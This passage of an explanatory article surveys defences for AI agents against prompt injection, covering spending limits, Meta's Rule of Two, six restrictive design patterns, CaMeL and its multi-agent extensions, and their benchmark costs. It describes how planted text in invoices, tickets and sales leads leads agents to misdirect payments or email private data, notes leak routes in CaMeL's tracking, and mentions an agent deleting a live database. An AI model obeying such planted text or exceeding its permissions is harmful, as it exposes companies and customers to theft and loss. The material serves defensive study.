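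If a $25,000 daily limit resets at midnight, an agent can pay out $25,000 just before midnight and another $25,000 just after, so a limit over any 24-hour period is safer. The limit should apply to the company's whole account, because ten agents with separate $25,000 limits could pay out $250,000. The agents must not be able to change the limit.

A limit on the daily total offers much less protection if nobody notices the failure, because at $25,000 a day the loss is back to $200,000 after eight days. A list of approved payees would help, because money sent to a genuine supplier by mistake is easier to recover than money sent to a fraudster. But the list offers no protection if the agent can add to it. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026) warns that an agent able to create vendors, approve invoices and release payments can give one identity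 powers that financial controls have kept separate for decades.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A spending limit caps how much money a company can lose to a hostile invoice. Another approach is to design the agent so that text in an invoice can't determine which action the agent takes.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is the simplest version. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

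- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent can read text the attacker planted, reach private data and send it out. If a task requires all three abilities, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously and that a person or some other reliable check should supervise it.

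The kettle shop's refund agent has all three. The shop could remove A by letting the agent read only requests written by staff, or it could restrict C by having an employee approve each refund. Removing B isn't practical because the agent needs the order records. Both workable options take up staff time that the agent was supposed to save.

An agent can also change its configuration partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent searches the internet first, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

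Meta has published no measurements of how much protection the rule provides, and says the rule doesn't address agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. An agent that reads only its own company's files but can delete a live database complies with the rule, because it has only B and C. PocketOS lost its database even though no hostile input was involved.

Removing A is also hard because company records include text written by outsiders. For an internal coding agent, Meta suggests filtering data by who wrote it. In the Agentforce demonstration, the hostile text was in an ordinary sales lead, so such a filter would have had to trace the text to the public web form.

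### Six patterns that restrict the agent

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, the input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to build an agent that at least partly follows this principle.

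| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Cause the wrong choice from the list, if it is in the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about its own document |
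| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another, without tools, reads outside data | Change the values that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program before it reads outside data | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the removal |

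In one of their examples, an assistant has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If a single agent reads all the files, text in one file could make the agent collect and send other private documents. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still be forwarded as an invoice, but an attacker could achieve the same by sending a fake invoice.

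For a customer service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector or context minimisation. With an action selector, the kettle shop's chatbot might have three actions: send a link to the order, ask for a photo, and pass the request to an employee. A hostile ticket could then trigger the wrong action, but not a refund or an export of the customer list.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten hypothetical applications but don't measure how well the patterns protect agents or how much usefulness the agents lose. In principle, the agents become less useful because each pattern deliberately prevents them from doing arbitrary tasks. The shop's agent, for example, couldn't handle the half-paid gift card unless someone had added that case to its list. The researchers accept this restriction because they doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable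 guarantees while those agents depend on the current kind of language model.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines the dual-model and code-then-execute patterns and tracks where every piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains its parts. A privileged model sees the user's request but no outside data, and writes a short program to carry out the task. A quarantined model reads the outside data but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

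If an employee asked for a refund on a particular ticket, the program might look like this:

```
ticket = read_ticket(ticket_id)
order_number = quarantined_model("Find the order number", ticket)
order = look_up_order(order_number)
refund(order.card, order.amount)
```

Text planted in the ticket can make the quarantined model return the wrong order number, but it can't add a line that emails the customer list to a stranger, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the ticket.

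A wrong order number could still cause a wrong refund, so CaMeL labels each value with its sources and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter applies the company's policies to those labels. One policy might allow the refund only if the order belongs to the customer who opened the ticket. A stricter policy that let nothing from a ticket influence a refund would block every refund, because even the order lookup depends on the ticket.

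### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks in which some tool results contain planted instructions. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of CaMeL on the full set. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without its policies, and compared it with their own agent, Randori. Both teams propose competing designs, so neither is a neutral judge of CaMeL.

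| Source | Design | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, policies off | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, policies on | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Randori | 2 of 432 | 36 of 48 |

SecureClaw completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Its attack rate was low, though CaMeL's was the lowest in the comparison. The team had to adapt CaMeL's published code to run the test, which may account for some of the difference.

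In the banking tests, turning on the policies stopped the one attack that had succeeded with GPT-5.2, but cut completed tasks from 32 to 18. The benchmark probably understates the policies' value, because in about two-thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that the agent's plan would never use. Separating planning from reading was usually enough to defeat those attacks. An attacker who knew the kettle shop's process would instead try to change the order number or the amount, which only the policies protect. Some of CaMeL's attack runs also never finished, and the totals exclude them.

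Randori avoids much of the loss in completed tasks through what Garby and colleagues call endorsement. Before the agent sees any outside data, its program can declare that a particular piece of that data may influence a sensitive action. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the program can endorse the file's contents. When the researchers removed this option, the share of completed tasks fell by 10 to 13 percentage points for the two models they tested.

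Both successful attacks on Randori exploited this kind of task. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the contents with a different payment request. An invoice agent regularly faces the same risk because its job is to take a payee and an amount from a document that an outsider wrote. Tracking where the data came from doesn't show whether the invoice is genuine. The company still has to compare it with a purchase order and verified bank details.

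Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. The steps a program takes can reveal something about a private value even if the program never copies it, and CaMeL misses some of these cases. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop that it doesn't track, so repeated attempts could leak a secret a little at a time. Randori tracks its retries and runs them on simulated data before it touches anything real. Its tracking rests on computer-checked proofs, but these still allow a small leak, because whether a program finishes can reveal something about private data.

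### When several agents each have CaMeL

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that CaMeL's guarantee for a single agent doesn't carry over to agents that work together. In their test, one agent read a database of fictional job applicants, another coordinated the work, and a third sent notifications. All three used CaMeL with no policies. Text planted in the database could not change the plans of the first two agents. But the coordinator put a summary of the data into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

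Multi-CaMeL divides each message between agents into two parts, one with trusted instructions and one with data that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. The interpreter rejects any message that puts tool results in the instructions.

On a version of AgentDojo for linked agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. These rates are averages over five models, and two older ones, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for most of the successful attacks without CaMeL. Without CaMeL, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, and 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that these results don't show immunity, because attackers who adapt to a model have beaten every frontier model in large contests.

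The effect on task completion was easier to measure. On another benchmark, of industrial maintenance and similar professional tasks, giving each agent CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest models. A company using a recent model would therefore complete noticeably fewer tasks in exchange for protection against attackers who are better than the benchmark's. That may be worth it for an agent that can make payments, but probably not for one that drafts summaries.

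CaMeL applies its policies one tool call at a time, so a plan that lacks a required approval may run for an hour before CaMeL blocks its last step. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts the whole program into a model of its possible paths and checks them against rules before anything runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path as an example and tries to repair the program. The shop could use this to require that every refund follow an order lookup. CaMeLoT can reject some safe programs because it simplifies loops, and it can't check rules that depend on actual amounts until the program runs.

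### Which official advice is binding?

None of the guidance from OWASP, NIST or the Australian government's August 2026 report is binding.

| Source | Advice on limiting damage | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's list for agents, December 2025 | Give agents the least autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires | Voluntary advice from a community project |
| NIST's request and summary, January and May 2026 | Collects and reports other people's views | Evidence for future work |
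| Reid and colleagues, August 2026 | Choose from a range of controls according to who governs the agents | Voluntary; commits the Australian government to nothing |

OWASP (2025) gives the broadest advice. It highlights the hijacking of agents' behaviour, the misuse of tools and the abuse of identity and privileges. According to TechRepublic, its main remedies are limits on what agents may do, strict input validation, minimal permissions and human oversight. Its principle of "least agency" goes beyond minimal permissions and also covers how many decisions an agent should make for itself. For example, a refund agent with narrow permissions can still have too much autonomy if it decides alone which customers deserve a refund.

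In January, NIST asked companies and researchers how to secure agents. Riggs and colleagues published a summary of the answers in May. A company could use the summary to see where practitioners agree, but can't meaningfully comply with it.

Reid and colleagues are far more specific. Besides narrower authority at each handover and repeated checks, they suggest structured forms instead of free text between agents, caps on the number of helper agents, and the ability to return to an earlier state. They also suggest separating data from instructions, as the dual-model pattern and CaMeL do. Like OWASP, they suggest first considering whether a fixed workflow could do the job without an autonomous agent. They don't prescribe any of these measures, because the right controls depend on the stakes and the cost.

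Their main addition is to ask who can apply each control. The kettle shop can enforce its own rules on every agent it runs. But if a customer uses her own agent to write a ticket, the shop can't limit what that agent does, so it has to build the limits into its own systems.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give more restrictive advice, to use agents only for low-risk tasks, but this is also voluntary. A company's binding duties come from laws that apply whether or not it uses agents, such as the British and European rules on authenticating electronic payments. Voluntary advice can become binding by agreement. Reid and colleagues note that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires logging of the full chain of actions, but only for companies that commit to the standard. A large customer could impose the same duty on a supplier by writing it into their contract.
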